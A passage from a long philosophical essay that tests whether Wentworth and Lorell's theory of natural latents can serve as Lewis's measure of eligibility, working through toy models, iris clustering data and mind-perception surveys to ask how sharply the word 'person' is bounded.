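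They have different medians only if the coin is close to fair. With 1,000 flips Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she is in real doubt for about 6 per cent of the possible biases. Her doubt in those cases is about one bit, which suggests an average of roughly 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within twice that, or about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves the bound, because Carol has no doubt about the first batch's median after seeing that batch. A direct calculation gives a true figure of about 0.04 bits.

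Wentworth and Lorell expect a die's bias to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, because either batch is enough to estimate the bias well. The median is not a natural latent, although it nearly passes one of the tests. By a rough calculation, the two batches share nearly 4 bits of information and the median accounts for less than one, so its mediation error is about 3 bits.

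Temperature is the standard physical example of a natural latent. In a container of gas at equilibrium, a precise measurement of the temperature in any chunk gives nearly the same answer. Given the temperature, the molecules in two well-separated chunks are almost independent, because their motions are chaotic. So temperature is an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

Many sets of observables have no meaningful natural latent. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 always agree on something and are independent once its value is known. The earlier *Natural Latents* gives the example of just two flips of a coin of unknown bias. Because the flips sometimes differ, nothing that varies can be worked out with certainty from each flip alone. Only the empty latent, which is constant, is exactly redundant, and it leaves unexplained the 0.08 bits of information that the flips share if every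 bias is equally likely. That error is as large as the shared information itself, so the size of an error means little unless one compares it with how much information the observables share.

### From natural latents to eligibility

Lewis held that a word means whichever candidate best combines fit with use and eligibility, but his theory lacked a workable measure of eligibility. Natural latents could supply one if "more eligible" meant "closer to being a natural latent". Nobody seems to have proposed this in print. Wentworth and Lorell come close when they suggest that agents who want to communicate can look for natural latents and "use words to denote" them. But that is advice about what to use words for, while Lewis's claim was about what words already mean. Connecting the two takes several steps, each of which could be challenged.

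Lewis's candidates are properties, such as being gold, whereas a natural latent is a variable that takes different values in different cases. The obvious way to match them is to treat a property as one value of a variable. "Gold" would be one value of the variable "what this lump is made of", just as 20 degrees is one value of temperature. A property would then be eligible to the extent that it is one value of an approximate natural latent. Among the things that have the property, one observable should provide no further information about another, and each observable should be enough to determine whether a thing has the property.

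For example, suppose half the lumps in the prospectors' river are quartz, a quarter are gold and a quarter are fool's gold. The observables are a lump's density and the colour of the mark it leaves on an unglazed tile. If the tests are reliable, either one distinguishes the three minerals. The errors, in bits, are as follows.

| Candidate meaning of "gold" | Information the tests still share among members | Doubt about membership after one test |
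|---|---|---|
| The element gold | 0 | 0 |
| Gold or fool's gold | 1 | 0 |
| Anything that has mass | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gold dug up on a Tuesday | 0 | 0.15 |

If a prospector knows only that a lump is gold or fool's gold, its density will still help him predict the mark it will leave, so "gold or fool's gold" is not one value of a natural latent. He can't tell from either test what day the lump was dug up, so the Tuesday candidate fails too. Only the element has no errors. The order of the other three depends on how much weight each kind of error gets. Wentworth and Lorell give no rule for this because they had no need to rank properties.

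This changes one result from the earlier example. With the invented figures for naturalness, "anything that has mass" won when fit counted for very little. On the new measure it is less eligible than the element, and it also fits the prospectors' use less well, so it loses under any weighting of the two factors. The wider class that includes fool's gold can still win if fit counts for enough. The measure rules out one absurd rival, but how to weigh use against naturalness remains vague.

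Having mass scores badly because every lump has mass, so learning that a lump has it does not distinguish that lump from any other. That reasonably counts against having mass as a candidate meaning of "gold", but it doesn't cast doubt on mass being a fundamental property. Lewis used naturalness for many purposes besides meaning, and Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, considers what to say if one doubts that a single characteristic could serve them all. A defender of the new measure should probably claim only that it captures what matters to meaning, not everything Lewis meant by "natural".

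The defender also needs a reason why natural latents should matter to meaning, and the best available one comes from how people learn words. Two speakers who have seen different examples can settle on the same concept only if either set of examples would have been enough to work it out, which is roughly what redundancy requires. They will also want the concept to contain as much as possible of what the examples have in common, and the largest redundant latent is the natural one, if a natural latent exists. So many words probably stand for something close to a natural latent. This conclusion is closer to Dorr and Hawthorne's proposal, that natural properties are easier to refer to, than to the view that naturalness settles what a word means when use leaves it open. To reach the second view, the defender has to accept Lewis's balancing rule on independent grounds, because the theorems don't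 support that rule.

### How this differs from counting the length of definitions

Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition, which made green the complicated property for speakers who started with "grue" and "bleen". Measuring naturalness by natural latents avoids this. We can call the first postcard "boatle" if it has a boat and an even digit, or a castle and an odd digit. Someone whose basic words were "boatle" and "even" would need a long definition for "boat". But the errors would be the same whichever words were basic, because they depend only on probabilities, and renaming a card's possible states doesn't change those. Being boatle has a mediation error of one bit and a redundancy error of one bit, because the second card gives no clue to the first card's digit, while the picture has no errors.

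Lewis's measure also depends on which methods one allows for building complex predicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties* point out that changing these methods may change the ranking significantly. Natural latents don't require this choice, but they do require probabilities, which definitional length does not.

The ranking depends on whose probabilities we use. If they are the speaker's, a property could become more eligible because the speaker changed his mind about how often two features go together. If they are the interpreter's, interpreters with different opinions would get different rankings for the same speakers. Williams similarly objected that measuring eligibility in the interpreter's own language would make the answer depend on an arbitrary fact about the interpreter. The alternative is to use frequencies in the world. The earlier *Natural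 Latents* suggests this, though only in a toy model, where the observables have true frequencies and different agents introduce their own latents to account for them.

Using real frequencies makes the measure independent of anyone's opinions, but it also makes naturalness contingent. If gold and fool's gold had always occurred fused in the same proportions, the two tests would not distinguish them, and the mixture would be as eligible as any element. Lewis would have objected, since he wrote that a property is natural or unnatural "simpliciter, not relative to one or another world". The encyclopedia's notes describe the philosopher Ross Cameron as unusual in allowing that it might be contingent which properties are more natural. A defender of natural latents has to agree with him, at least about eligibility. That may be acceptable for a theory of meaning, since we use our words in this world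 and not in others.

The greatest advantage of natural latents is that they could rank high-level kinds such as cats and shoes, which definitional length could not do. Measuring how close "cat" is to a natural latent requires only the statistics of observable features, such as how an animal looks, moves and sounds. So one could at least ask whether a bodily or a mental candidate for "person" is closer to a natural latent, without defining either in microphysical terms.

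The measure does not guarantee that any candidate will score well. Cats form a good candidate because they have many features in common, and each feature is a fairly good clue to the rest. Many properties that people care about may have no such cluster of features, and then every candidate would score poorly.

### When the latent is unique

The proof that two natural latents carry the same information depends on three conditions, all of which matter if the measure is to pick out one meaning.

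The theorem compares latents over the same observables, X1 and X2, and someone who divides the world into different observables may find a different latent. The philosopher Matej Drobňák reaches a similar conclusion about Lewis's criterion, which he thinks works properly only if all the candidates are defined in terms of the same fundamental properties and relations. Ranking candidates for "person" would therefore need one set of observables that suits them all.

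The theorem covers only agents who already agree on the probabilities of the observables. If Bob thinks that the printer tosses a new coin for each postcard, he expects the cards to be independent and needs no latent to explain them, so nothing in his model determines Alice's picture. The theorem also requires each agent's latent to account for the whole connection between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell let the latents fall slightly short of this, but their theorem still requires the two agents' predictions to match exactly.

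Finally, a natural latent has to exist. As the two coin flips illustrate, observables can be related without sharing anything that either reveals. The theorem still holds in that case, but there is no natural latent for it to apply to. This condition is the hardest to check for a word like "person", because nobody has written down the observables or estimated their joint distribution.

### Whether the mathematics supports the claims made for it

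Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the best-known criticism of Wentworth's work on abstraction. Soares shares the hope behind it and had pursued a similar idea himself. In 2023, after many hours going through the theorems with Wentworth, he called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", though he was discussing work that came before natural latents. One theorem held only for an infinite collection of variables, and Soares had found an example in which the result for infinitely many variables was not the limit of the results for finite numbers of them. He pointed out that there are only finitely many windows, so the theorem could not explain why people have the concept of a window. He thought another theorem assumed what needed explaining, the existence of a small summary of a large amount of data.

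Wentworth agreed that there was a large gap between having a small set of underlying facts and having a simple way to estimate them from observations, and that he had paid it too little attention. He also admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases, though he doubted that this explained their whole disagreement. Chan, Lang and Jenner had also objected to the reliance on infinite limits, and to the lack of experiments. Wentworth accepted the first objection. He answered the second by saying that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and was not yet trying to build a case to convince others.

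The 2025 paper removes the objection about infinity, at least for its own theorems, which hold for two observables and have explicit error bounds. The bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large batches. But their only worked calculation is about coin flips, and their other examples are a gas, a die and an abstract random process. They do not show that "window" or "tree" is a natural latent over anything, let alone "person". According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, the programme has the equivalent of one to ten full-time staff.

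The new theorems do not address another of Soares's doubts. He guessed that if the definition of a natural abstraction is loose enough to include windows, a great many things will qualify, and which ones a mind pays attention to will depend on its design, training and goals. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to agents who are already predicting the same two parts of the world. It does not imply that minds with different goals will choose the same parts.

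## How sharp a boundary a single natural latent would give

In the best case for natural latents, people agree on which observables to use and how often each combination of them occurs, and exactly one natural latent is close to how they use the word "person". On Lewis's account, the word would then probably refer to that latent rather than to some arbitrary grouping. But an embryo becomes an adult gradually, so we could know which latent the word referred to and still be unable to say whether it covered an embryo a few days old.

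### Clusters before words

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell explain how a child could attach a word to the right latent, starting from the number of things the word might mean. Suppose a child notices ten yes-or-no features, such as whether something has fur and whether it moves. The features can combine in 1,024 ways, and a new word might or might not apply to each, so it has 2 to the power of 1,024 possible meanings. If all of these were equally likely, she would need 1,024 labelled examples to be sure of the right one. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a child who receives a million bits of visual input would need far more examples than there are atoms in the known universe, whereas real children need a handful, and sometimes only one.

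In Wentworth and Lorell's model, a learner sorts what she sees into clusters before she hears the words for them. The members of each cluster resemble one another in many ways at once. When someone points at a dog and says "dog", she only has to attach the word to the cluster that contains that dog, so learning the words for ten clusters would take about ten examples.

In this model, the observables are a thing's features and the latent is the label of its cluster. The label mediates if the features are independent of one another within each cluster. Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition here requires only that someone could confidently work out the label while ignoring any one feature. With two features, that means working it out from either one alone. If both conditions hold and two people make the same predictions about new things, their labels will nearly match even if they sorted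 the old things by different methods.

Lorell tested this on a standard dataset that gives the length and width of the sepals and petals of about 150 irises. He ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Ignoring one of the four measurements lost between 0.004 and 0.177 of the about 1.57 bits of information about a flower's cluster. Knowing a flower's label from one run left 0.222 bits of uncertainty about its label from the other. The program assumes that measurements are independent within each cluster, so mediation held automatically and the experiment tested only redundancy. The two runs also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, and Wentworth and Lorell do not yet know how to allow for that.

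Wentworth and Lorell sketch a fuller account for words such as "teacup". A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so its shape is roughly a natural latent over its states at different times. The shapes of many objects then form clusters, and "teacup" refers to one of them. They admit that they have not said which features of a shape matter for clustering, and call this probably the biggest gap in the sketch. The sketch also covers only rigid objects, so it does not extend to persons as it stands.

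Still, the model explains why nobody has to tell a child that "person" doesn't mean "person not born on a Tuesday". Suppose that half the things she meets are persons and half are furniture, and that either a thing's looks or its sounds are enough to tell them apart. "Person" then has no redundancy or mediation error. "Person not born on a Tuesday" has a redundancy error of about 0.3 bits, because neither looks nor sounds reveal the day someone was born. Its mediation error is also about 0.3 bits, because it groups people born on a Tuesday with chairs, and within that group a thing's looks still help predict its sounds. The child would not find "person not born on a Tuesday" among her clusters, so she would never consider it as a meaning.

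### Cases between two clusters

Real clusters overlap more than persons and furniture do. A beach might have equal numbers of two kinds of shell, a small kind averaging 40 mm long and 2 mm thick and a large kind averaging 60 mm long and 3 mm thick. Within each kind, length and thickness are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 5 mm and 0.25 mm. They are also independent within each kind, so the kind mediates between them exactly. Either measurement alone leaves an average of 0.087 bits of uncertainty about the kind, which makes the kind an approximate natural latent with a fairly small error.

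Someone who knows only a shell's length can work out how likely it is to be of the large kind:

| Length of shell | If the two kinds are equally common | If the small kind is twice as common |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mm | 2% | 1% |
| 48 mm | 17% | 9% |
| 50 mm | 50% | 33% |
| 52 mm | 83% | 71% |
| 55 mm | 98% | 96% |

If the kinds are equally common, a shell 50 mm long and 2.5 mm thick is as likely to be of one kind as the other, and measuring it more accurately will not change that.

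The meaning of the one-half depends on what the kinds are. If they are species, the shell's parents belonged to one or the other, and the probability expresses our ignorance of which. But if a cluster label is only a convenient summary of features, someone who knew all the shell's features would have nothing relevant left to learn about it. The calculation is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether a borderline case is indeterminate or merely unknown.

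Getting a yes-or-no meaning from the probabilities requires a cutoff. A cutoff of one half leads to the fewest mistakes, but a warden who protects the large kind might reasonably protect any shell with a 20 per cent chance of belonging to it, while a dealer who has to refund disappointed customers might sell as large only those with a 95 per cent chance. The length at which the odds are even also depends on how common each kind is. If the small kind became twice as common, that length would rise from 50 mm to about 50.9 mm, although no shell had changed. If the boundary of "person" worked like this, whether a borderline being was a person could depend on how many other beings of various kinds there were.

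Natural latents guarantee that borderline cases are uncommon. An exact natural latent has none, because each observable determines the latent's value. With an approximate one, a case with even odds has one bit of uncertainty, so if the average uncertainty is 0.087 bits, at most 8.7 per cent of cases can have even odds. Wentworth and Lorell likewise say that the two conditions imply that clusters "don't overlap much". Even so, the four measurements of an iris together left an average of 0.099 bits of uncertainty about which cluster it belonged to. The guarantee limits only how often hard cases occur, so it doesn't help someone decide one.

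### Why rare disagreements barely affect the errors

Even if the latent has no sharp boundary, some precisifications of "person" might be closer to natural latents than others, and the closest could be what the word means. But if two precisifications disagree only in rare cases, their errors as natural latents can differ only slightly. Nobody seems to have published this limit, though it follows from the definitions in a few steps.

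Let Λ and Λ′ be two yes-or-no latents over the same observables, X1 and X2, that disagree about a fraction δ of cases. For example, Λ might start personhood at one point in an embryo's development and Λ′ a little later. Let D be a variable that records whether they disagree about a given case. If δ is small, D is nearly always "no" and so carries little information. Its uncertainty, in bits, is

h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂ (1 − δ)

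If they disagree about one case in a thousand, h(δ) is about 0.0114 bits.

Anyone who knows both Λ and D can work out Λ′, by copying Λ's answer where the two agree and reversing it where they disagree. So after looking at X1, a person's doubt about Λ′ is at most his doubt about Λ plus his doubt about D. If Λ has a redundancy error of at most ε, then

H(Λ′ | X1) ≤ H(Λ | X1) + h(δ) ≤ ε + h(δ)

and the same holds for X2.

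For mediation, we need one general fact: learning a variable changes the amount of information that two others share by at most the uncertainty of that variable. Suppose someone knows Λ and then learns D. The information that X1 and X2 still share changes by at most h(δ). He could equally describe what he now knows as Λ′ and D, since either pair determines the other. If he then forgets D and keeps only Λ′, the shared information again changes by at most h(δ). So if Λ has a mediation error of at most ε,

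I(X1; X2 | Λ′) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + 2h(δ) ≤ ε + 2h(δ)

where I(X1; X2 | Λ) is the information that the observables still share given Λ, which is the mediation error.

If two precisifications disagree about one case in a thousand, neither can score better than the other by more than 0.0114 bits on redundancy or 0.0228 bits on mediation. On the beach, "longer than 50 mm" and "longer than 50.1 mm" disagree about roughly one shell in a thousand.

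This is small compared with the errors in the iris data, where six of the eight redundancy errors that Lorell measured were larger than 0.0114 bits. The error from ignoring petal width was 0.089 bits in one run and 0.177 in the other. Both runs used the same program and the same flowers, yet their errors differed by more than seven times as much as those of the two precisifications could.

Early embryos are rare in this sense. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at any moment roughly five million embryos that will become babies are in their first two weeks, compared with more than eight billion people already born. Even if people and embryos were the only cases, two precisifications that disagreed only about these embryos would disagree about some six cases in ten thousand, and their redundancy errors could differ by at most 0.007 bits. Including the many embryos that do not survive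 might double or triple the number of embryos, but the limit would still be below 0.02 bits. The errors depend only on how often cases occur, so they don't reflect how enormously it matters to many people whether embryos are persons.

The same limit means that naturalness alone cannot rule out some absurd candidates. If we replace Tuesday with 29 February in the earlier example, both errors fall from about 0.3 bits to 0.004 bits. "Person not born on 29 February" is therefore almost as natural as "person", although it excludes more than five million living people. We can easily reject it because it fits use badly, since everyone calls people born on that day persons. A precisification that includes or excludes early embryos is harder to reject, because speakers disagree about whether early embryos are persons.

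### Choosing the candidate with the smallest error

A defender could reply that if two precisifications fit use equally well, the one with the smaller error would be the meaning, however small the difference. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, wrote that when we do nothing to settle the contest in favour of a less eligible candidate, "the more eligible wins by default". The limit on the errors does not refute this reply, because it allows small differences.

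But there are two errors and no rule for combining them. One precisification might do slightly better on redundancy while another does slightly better on mediation. A difference of a hundredth of a bit could easily reverse if one weighted the errors differently or added another observable. It could also reverse if the population changed, as the even-odds length did on the beach. The best-scoring precisification could then change from one year to the next without any speaker noticing or any embryo developing differently.

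It is also hard to see why such a small difference should matter to meaning. The best reason to connect natural latents with meaning was that people learn words from a few examples and still end up with the same concept. If two precisifications disagree about one case in a thousand, a learner who sees a hundred random examples has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none that distinguishes them. Learning from such examples therefore can't explain how speakers would come to share one of these meanings rather than the other, so it gives no reason to prefer the one with the slightly smaller error.

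The defender could count only the disputed cases instead of every case. Among early embryos, a precisification that begins personhood in the first week often disagrees with one that begins it in the second, so the limit would allow their errors to differ a lot. There might be a good natural latent among embryos, such as whether an embryo has implanted in the womb, if that affects many of its other features. But that would show only that implanted embryos form a natural class, not that they are the first persons. The defender would still have to explain why a latent over embryos should determine the boundary of a word that people learned mostly from adults and children.

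A modest defender might accept some indeterminacy. Schwarz argues that our language obviously has a fairly determinate interpretation, but that it is a "philosophical prejudice" to think this interpretation is perfectly determinate. A natural latent near "person" would fit this view well, because it would exclude the Tuesday candidate without having to settle when personhood begins.

### Whether nature has a gap

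Someone who wants more than this could hold that nature has a sharp gap at the right place. Gold and platinum have such a gap between them, because every gold atom has 79 protons, every platinum atom has 78, and no atom lies between them. Every cutoff inside such a gap sorts the actual cases the same way, so the cutoffs have the same errors and nobody needs to choose among them unless something turns up in the gap.

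Lewis thought that most ordinary things have no such gap at their edges. He begins *Many, but almost one* with a cloud in a clear sky. From the ground it may seem to have a sharp boundary, but it is a swarm of droplets that gradually thins out. Many collections of droplets, differing slightly in which outlying ones they include, are equally good candidates to be the cloud. If they all count, there are many clouds, and if none does, there are no clouds, but there is plainly just one. The philosopher Peter Unger called this the problem of the many.

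Lewis finds the same problem in a cat called Tibbles who is shedding her hair. As each hair works loose, there is a time when it is neither definitely part of her nor definitely not. If a thousand hairs are at that stage, there are at least 1,001 candidates to be the cat. Lewis also applies the problem to persons. If a person comes into existence gradually, he says, "there are questionable temporal parts at the beginning of every human life", whether the process takes years or nanoseconds.

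His solution is that we never decided exactly which candidate "cat" applies to, and were sensible not to. Whichever candidate we chose, there would be exactly one cat on the mat, so we can truly say that there is one. We cannot truly say which candidate it is, because any answer would be true on some choices and false on others. In a footnote, he considers whether eligibility could make the choice for us and says it is "no help here: nature is gradual", with no natural boundary separating one candidate from the rest.

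This is consistent with his remark that Bruce the cat is much easier to refer to than the cat-shaped chunk of matter behind him. Bruce and the chunk differ enormously, while the candidates for Tibbles differ by a few loose hairs, so eligibility can exclude the chunk without choosing among those candidates. Similarly, the errors of natural latents exclude the Tuesday candidate but hardly distinguish two starting points for personhood a few days apart.

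Lewis once mentioned the opposite view. According to Schwarz's *Against Magnetism* (2013), a footnote in Lewis's lecture "How Many Lives has Schrödinger's Cat?" (given in 2001 and published in 2004, after his death) raises the hypothesis that "the cloud" really refers to one of the many candidates because that candidate is "a mighty reference magnet". Schwarz adds that Lewis does not appear to endorse the idea, so the footnote gives little support for citing him in favor of a sharp boundary.

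Epistemicists need something to fix the exact boundaries they believe in. Schwarz's *Reference Magnetism* describes their theory as a classical form of magnetism, because it implies that "bald" stands for some precise property even though we can't tell which from facts about use. An epistemicist could say the same about "person", but natural latents would give him little reason to favour one boundary over its neighbours. Someone who believes that a soul enters each embryo at a particular moment could propose a definite boundary. But if the soul's arrival changed nothing observable, no latent that people could infer from observables would change at that moment either, so he would have to defend his boundary on other grounds.

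## Which natural latents lie near "person"

A blurred boundary is harder to accept when it is unclear which latent "person" stands for, and it is unclear because different choices of observables can give different latents. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the observables as separate places or times, but their mathematics doesn't require this or favour one choice over another. The choice matters a great deal for a human being, though it hardly matters for a container of gas, where almost any two well-separated chunks reveal the same temperature.

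### Four sets of observables

Nobody seems to have estimated a natural latent for human beings from data, so we have to judge which ones exist from common knowledge of human bodies and lives.

Two parts of one body, such as a drop of blood and a flake of skin, contain nearly the same DNA, so either is enough to identify whose body it came from, barring an identical twin or a transplant. DNA therefore satisfies redundancy well. It does not mediate between the samples on its own, because both also reflect the body's age, its health and whether it is alive. A latent that included these would come closer, but it would describe an organism rather than a mind, since nobody can work out a woman's memories from a drop of her blood. An oak has a latent of this kind too, so comparing parts of bodies gives no reason to set human beings apart from other living things.

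Another comparison is between one woman's states on two dates a year apart. Wentworth and Lorell describe a random process in which, over a given stretch of time, one part of the state almost certainly stays the same and another gets thoroughly mixed. They expect the unchanged part to be an approximate natural latent between the beginning and the end. Over a year, a woman's moods and meals leave little trace, while her native language, temperament, face, DNA and most of her old memories persist. The latent would include her continuing psychology and her continuing body, because both can be learned from her state on either date. It is fairly credible that the latent mediates between the two dates, although her home and job also persist and connect them.

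The match gets worse over a whole life, because no single latent does well for every pair of stages. A newborn has none of the memories she will have at eighty, so a latent that could be inferred from both stages would contain little more than her DNA and a few other bodily traits. It would leave out the memories she has at both seventy-nine and eighty, so it would not mediate between those years.

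A latent over one woman's life also distinguishes her from everyone else, but "person" is a general word, so something has to make her continuing psychology the same sort of thing as her brother's. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* starts from a similar question about colour, asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It proves that if a latent is approximately natural over a mixture of situations, and remains so when the proportions of the mixture change, then it is approximately natural in each situation. So a latent that stayed natural over any mixture of human lives would be natural over each of them. But the post deliberately leaves out how the theorem would apply to redness, and nobody has shown that any such latent exists for lives.

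One could also compare members of a population. If we draw two large groups of human beings at random, either group gives nearly the same estimate of average height, of what share of people can talk and of when children learn to walk. Given those figures, the groups are almost independent, as long as few families are split between them. Comparing two individuals would work much less well, because one of them might be mute. This latent captures typical human traits, which David Wiggins needed when he required a person to belong to a kind whose healthy, mature members have certain mental properties. But someone has to choose the population before drawing the groups, and adding chimpanzees, or one day uploads, would change the averages.

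The last set of observables is the behaviour of other people. A shopkeeper and a judge both speak to an adult, expect an answer and blame him if he steals. Either one's behaviour would often show whether he has the standing of a person. Dennett's condition that a person is the object of a certain attitude describes something close to this latent. Mediation is less credible, because the shopkeeper and the judge also respond to the man's age, wealth and reputation, so their behaviour remains correlated after we know his standing. Redundancy fails where people disagree, as when parents have named a foetus that the law does not protect. The latent also varies between societies. Farah and Heberlein (2007) note in *Personhood and Neuroscience* that slaves were once non-persons both in law and in people's beliefs.

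The choice of observables affects the hard cases as follows.

| Observables | What the latent captures | Early embryo | Permanent coma | Uploaded mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one body | Being a particular organism | Has it, once its cells form one organism | Has it | Lacks it |
| Stages of one adult life | Continuing body and psychology | Has little beyond the DNA | Has the bodily part | Has the mental part |
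| Members of a population | Typical human traits | Lacks most of them | Lacks the mental ones | Lacks the bodily ones |
| Treatment by other people | Social standing | People disagree | Has most of it | Depends on how people react |

### When body and mind come apart

A toy model, not taken from a published source, makes the conflict between body and mind precise. Suppose somebody meets a being on Monday and again on Friday. Each meeting reveals whether the being has a living human body (B) and whether it has a mind that can reason and know itself (M). Everything else about the meetings is unrelated noise. Half of all beings have such a body, half have such a mind, and a fraction δ have one without the other.

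Let h(δ) again be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the features disagree in a given case. The meetings share

I(X1; X2) = H(B, M) = 1 + h(δ)

bits of information. Because each meeting reveals both features, every latent made from B and M has a redundancy error of zero. The pair (B, M) also mediates exactly. If we know only B, the meetings still share whatever remains unknown about M:

I(X1; X2 | B) = H(M | B) = h(δ)

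The same holds with B and M exchanged. The table shows how the errors change as disagreements become rarer.

| Body and mind disagree in | Information the meetings share | Mediation error of the pair | Mediation error of B alone or M alone | Share of the information that one feature misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of cases (independent) | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit | 50% |
| One case in 10 | 1.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits | 32% |
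| One case in 1,000 | 1.011 bits | 0 | 0.011 bits | 1.1% |

If body and mind vary independently, only the pair is a natural latent, and either feature alone misses half of what the meetings have in common. If they disagree once in a thousand cases, each alone is an approximate natural latent with a tiny error, as expected from the limit on rare disagreements. Speakers who learned "person" in the second case could attach the word to either feature and understand one another perfectly until they met a being that had only one. Sider's bodily and mental candidates for what our talk of lasting persons refers to are in this position.

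The pair has no error in any row, but it has four values (both features, body only, mind only and neither), so it doesn't supply a meaning for a yes-or-no word. By the uniqueness theorem, every other exact natural latent over these meetings makes the same fourfold division. The theorem doesn't determine which of the four values count as persons. Two speakers could agree entirely about the latent and still disagree about whether something with only the mind feature is a person.

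If we score each property separately, as with the candidates for "gold", having both a body and a mind scores best. Among beings that have both, Monday's meeting gives no further information about Friday's, whereas among beings with a body it still gives 0.011 bits if one body in a thousand lacks a mind. The score therefore slightly favours a strict meaning of "person" that excludes coma patients and uploads.

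This is weak support for the strict meaning, because narrower terms generally score better. People learn far more than two features when they meet somebody. If they also learned whether somebody was left-handed, "right-handed person" would score better than "person" in the same way, and "Anne" would score better than both. The model avoids this only because it includes just two features. A defender of the measure would have to explain which features count before any general word could score best.

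The model's result also depends on who observes, even if the beings stay the same. Suppose that on Monday a doctor examines the being's body and learns nothing about its mind, and on Friday a correspondent exchanges letters with it and learns nothing about its body. X1 is then B and X2 is M. If the features are independent, the two observers share no information, and the only exact natural latent is the empty one. If the features disagree once in a thousand cases, either feature alone is an approximate natural latent, now with a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.011 bits. The pair is not an exact natural latent in either case.

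The approximate latents would also stop being approximately natural if the population changed enough. In the original version, B alone has a small error only while odd cases are rare. If uploads and similar cases went from one in a thousand to one in ten, its error would rise from 0.011 to 0.47 bits. The pair's error would stay at zero, so the pair meets the condition that a latent should remain natural when the mixture changes, while neither feature alone does.

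### How people divide up minds

The model treats having a mind as one yes-or-no feature, but psychologists who have studied how ordinary people think about minds mostly find that people judge them on more than one scale.

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports the results of 2,399 online surveys completed by 2,040 people. In each survey, the respondent compared 13 characters, two at a time, on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. The characters included a foetus, a baby, several adults, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dead woman, a dog, a frog, a robot and God. The researchers averaged the ratings for 18 mental capacities and looked for a few underlying scales that would explain them. One, which they called Experience, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and covered hunger, fear, pain and eight other capacities.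 Another, Agency, accounted for 8 per cent and covered self-control, planning, morality and four others. Respondents thought God had a great deal of Agency and little Experience.

The two scales correlated with different moral judgements. How much a character was judged to deserve punishment correlated at 0.82 with Agency but only 0.22 with Experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. Locke's forensic notion of a person combined responsibility with the capacity for happiness and misery, but these respondents tended to separate them. Other judgements, such as whether a character had a soul, correlated with both scales. The survey asked about minds, not the word "person", and covered only 13 characters, so it is indirect evidence about what the word means. But it suggests that people have two reasons for treating something as a person,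 and that one can apply to a being without the other.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that comparing characters on one capacity shows how people rank beings, not which capacities they think belong together. So they asked each participant to rate a being on 40 capacities. In two studies with about 400 people each, the being was a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what these can do. In another, 431 people each rated one of 21 things ranging from a stapler to an adult. In every study, the capacities fell into three groups, which they named body (such as hunger and pain), heart (such as guilt and pride) and mind (such as memory and sight).

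Before running these studies, they repeated the 2007 procedure with 248 people and got Experience and Agency again. They got the same two scales when they applied that procedure to their own 40 capacities. So the difference came from what the survey asked people to compare, much as a different choice of observables can produce a different natural latent.

Studies disagree on the number of scales. *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (Malle, 2019) also found three, but different ones: feelings, moral and mental self-regulation, and dealing with the outside world through perception, memory and communication. In some conditions, two of these split, making five. The number depends partly on the rule used to decide how many scales to keep. When Malle asked 100 people which capacities they would want in a home robot, two common rules suggested between six and thirteen scales,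 and a stricter one suggested three or four. The stricter rule corrects for apparent scales that unrelated ratings produce by chance. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), a study of 181 people, supports the original two, while *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) lists rival models with one, three and five.

AI systems are a useful test because many people think that they have some of these capacities and not others. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 people rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. According to a summary by the Sentience Institute (2025), they rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants on agency, and low on experience. ChatGPT was rated more highly for thinking in Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), where 529 participants placed it above infants, animals and robots, though below adults. On experience,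 they placed it below everything except robots. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the first study averaged over many kinds of AI system and used a scale that included planning and acting, while the second asked about a single chatbot known for its conversation.

*Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), a doctoral thesis based on eleven experiments, found that people frequently attribute both agency and experience to AI systems. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* (2025), Pauketat, Shank and colleagues described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither in four experiments, which had 2,702 participants in total according to the Sentience Institute. The word "sentient" increased moral consideration more than "autonomous" did, while "autonomous" increased the sense of threat more. Calling the AI sentient also made people think it more autonomous, and this effect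 was stronger than the reverse. People therefore don't treat the two traits as independent.

To reflect these findings, the toy model would need at least two mental features, one for thinking and one for feeling. In human adults they almost always occur together, so speakers have had little need to choose between them. Many people now believe that chatbots have one without the other. If each meeting revealed whether something had a body, could think and could feel, and none of these could be inferred from the others, the natural latent could have up to eight values, and "person" would have to cover only some of them.

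### Why a statistical factor need not be a natural latent

Scales such as Experience look like latent variables, since each one summarises many ratings with one number. The observables in these studies are people's answers about babies and robots, so even a perfect natural latent over them would describe how people think about minds, and might not correspond to any division among the beings themselves.

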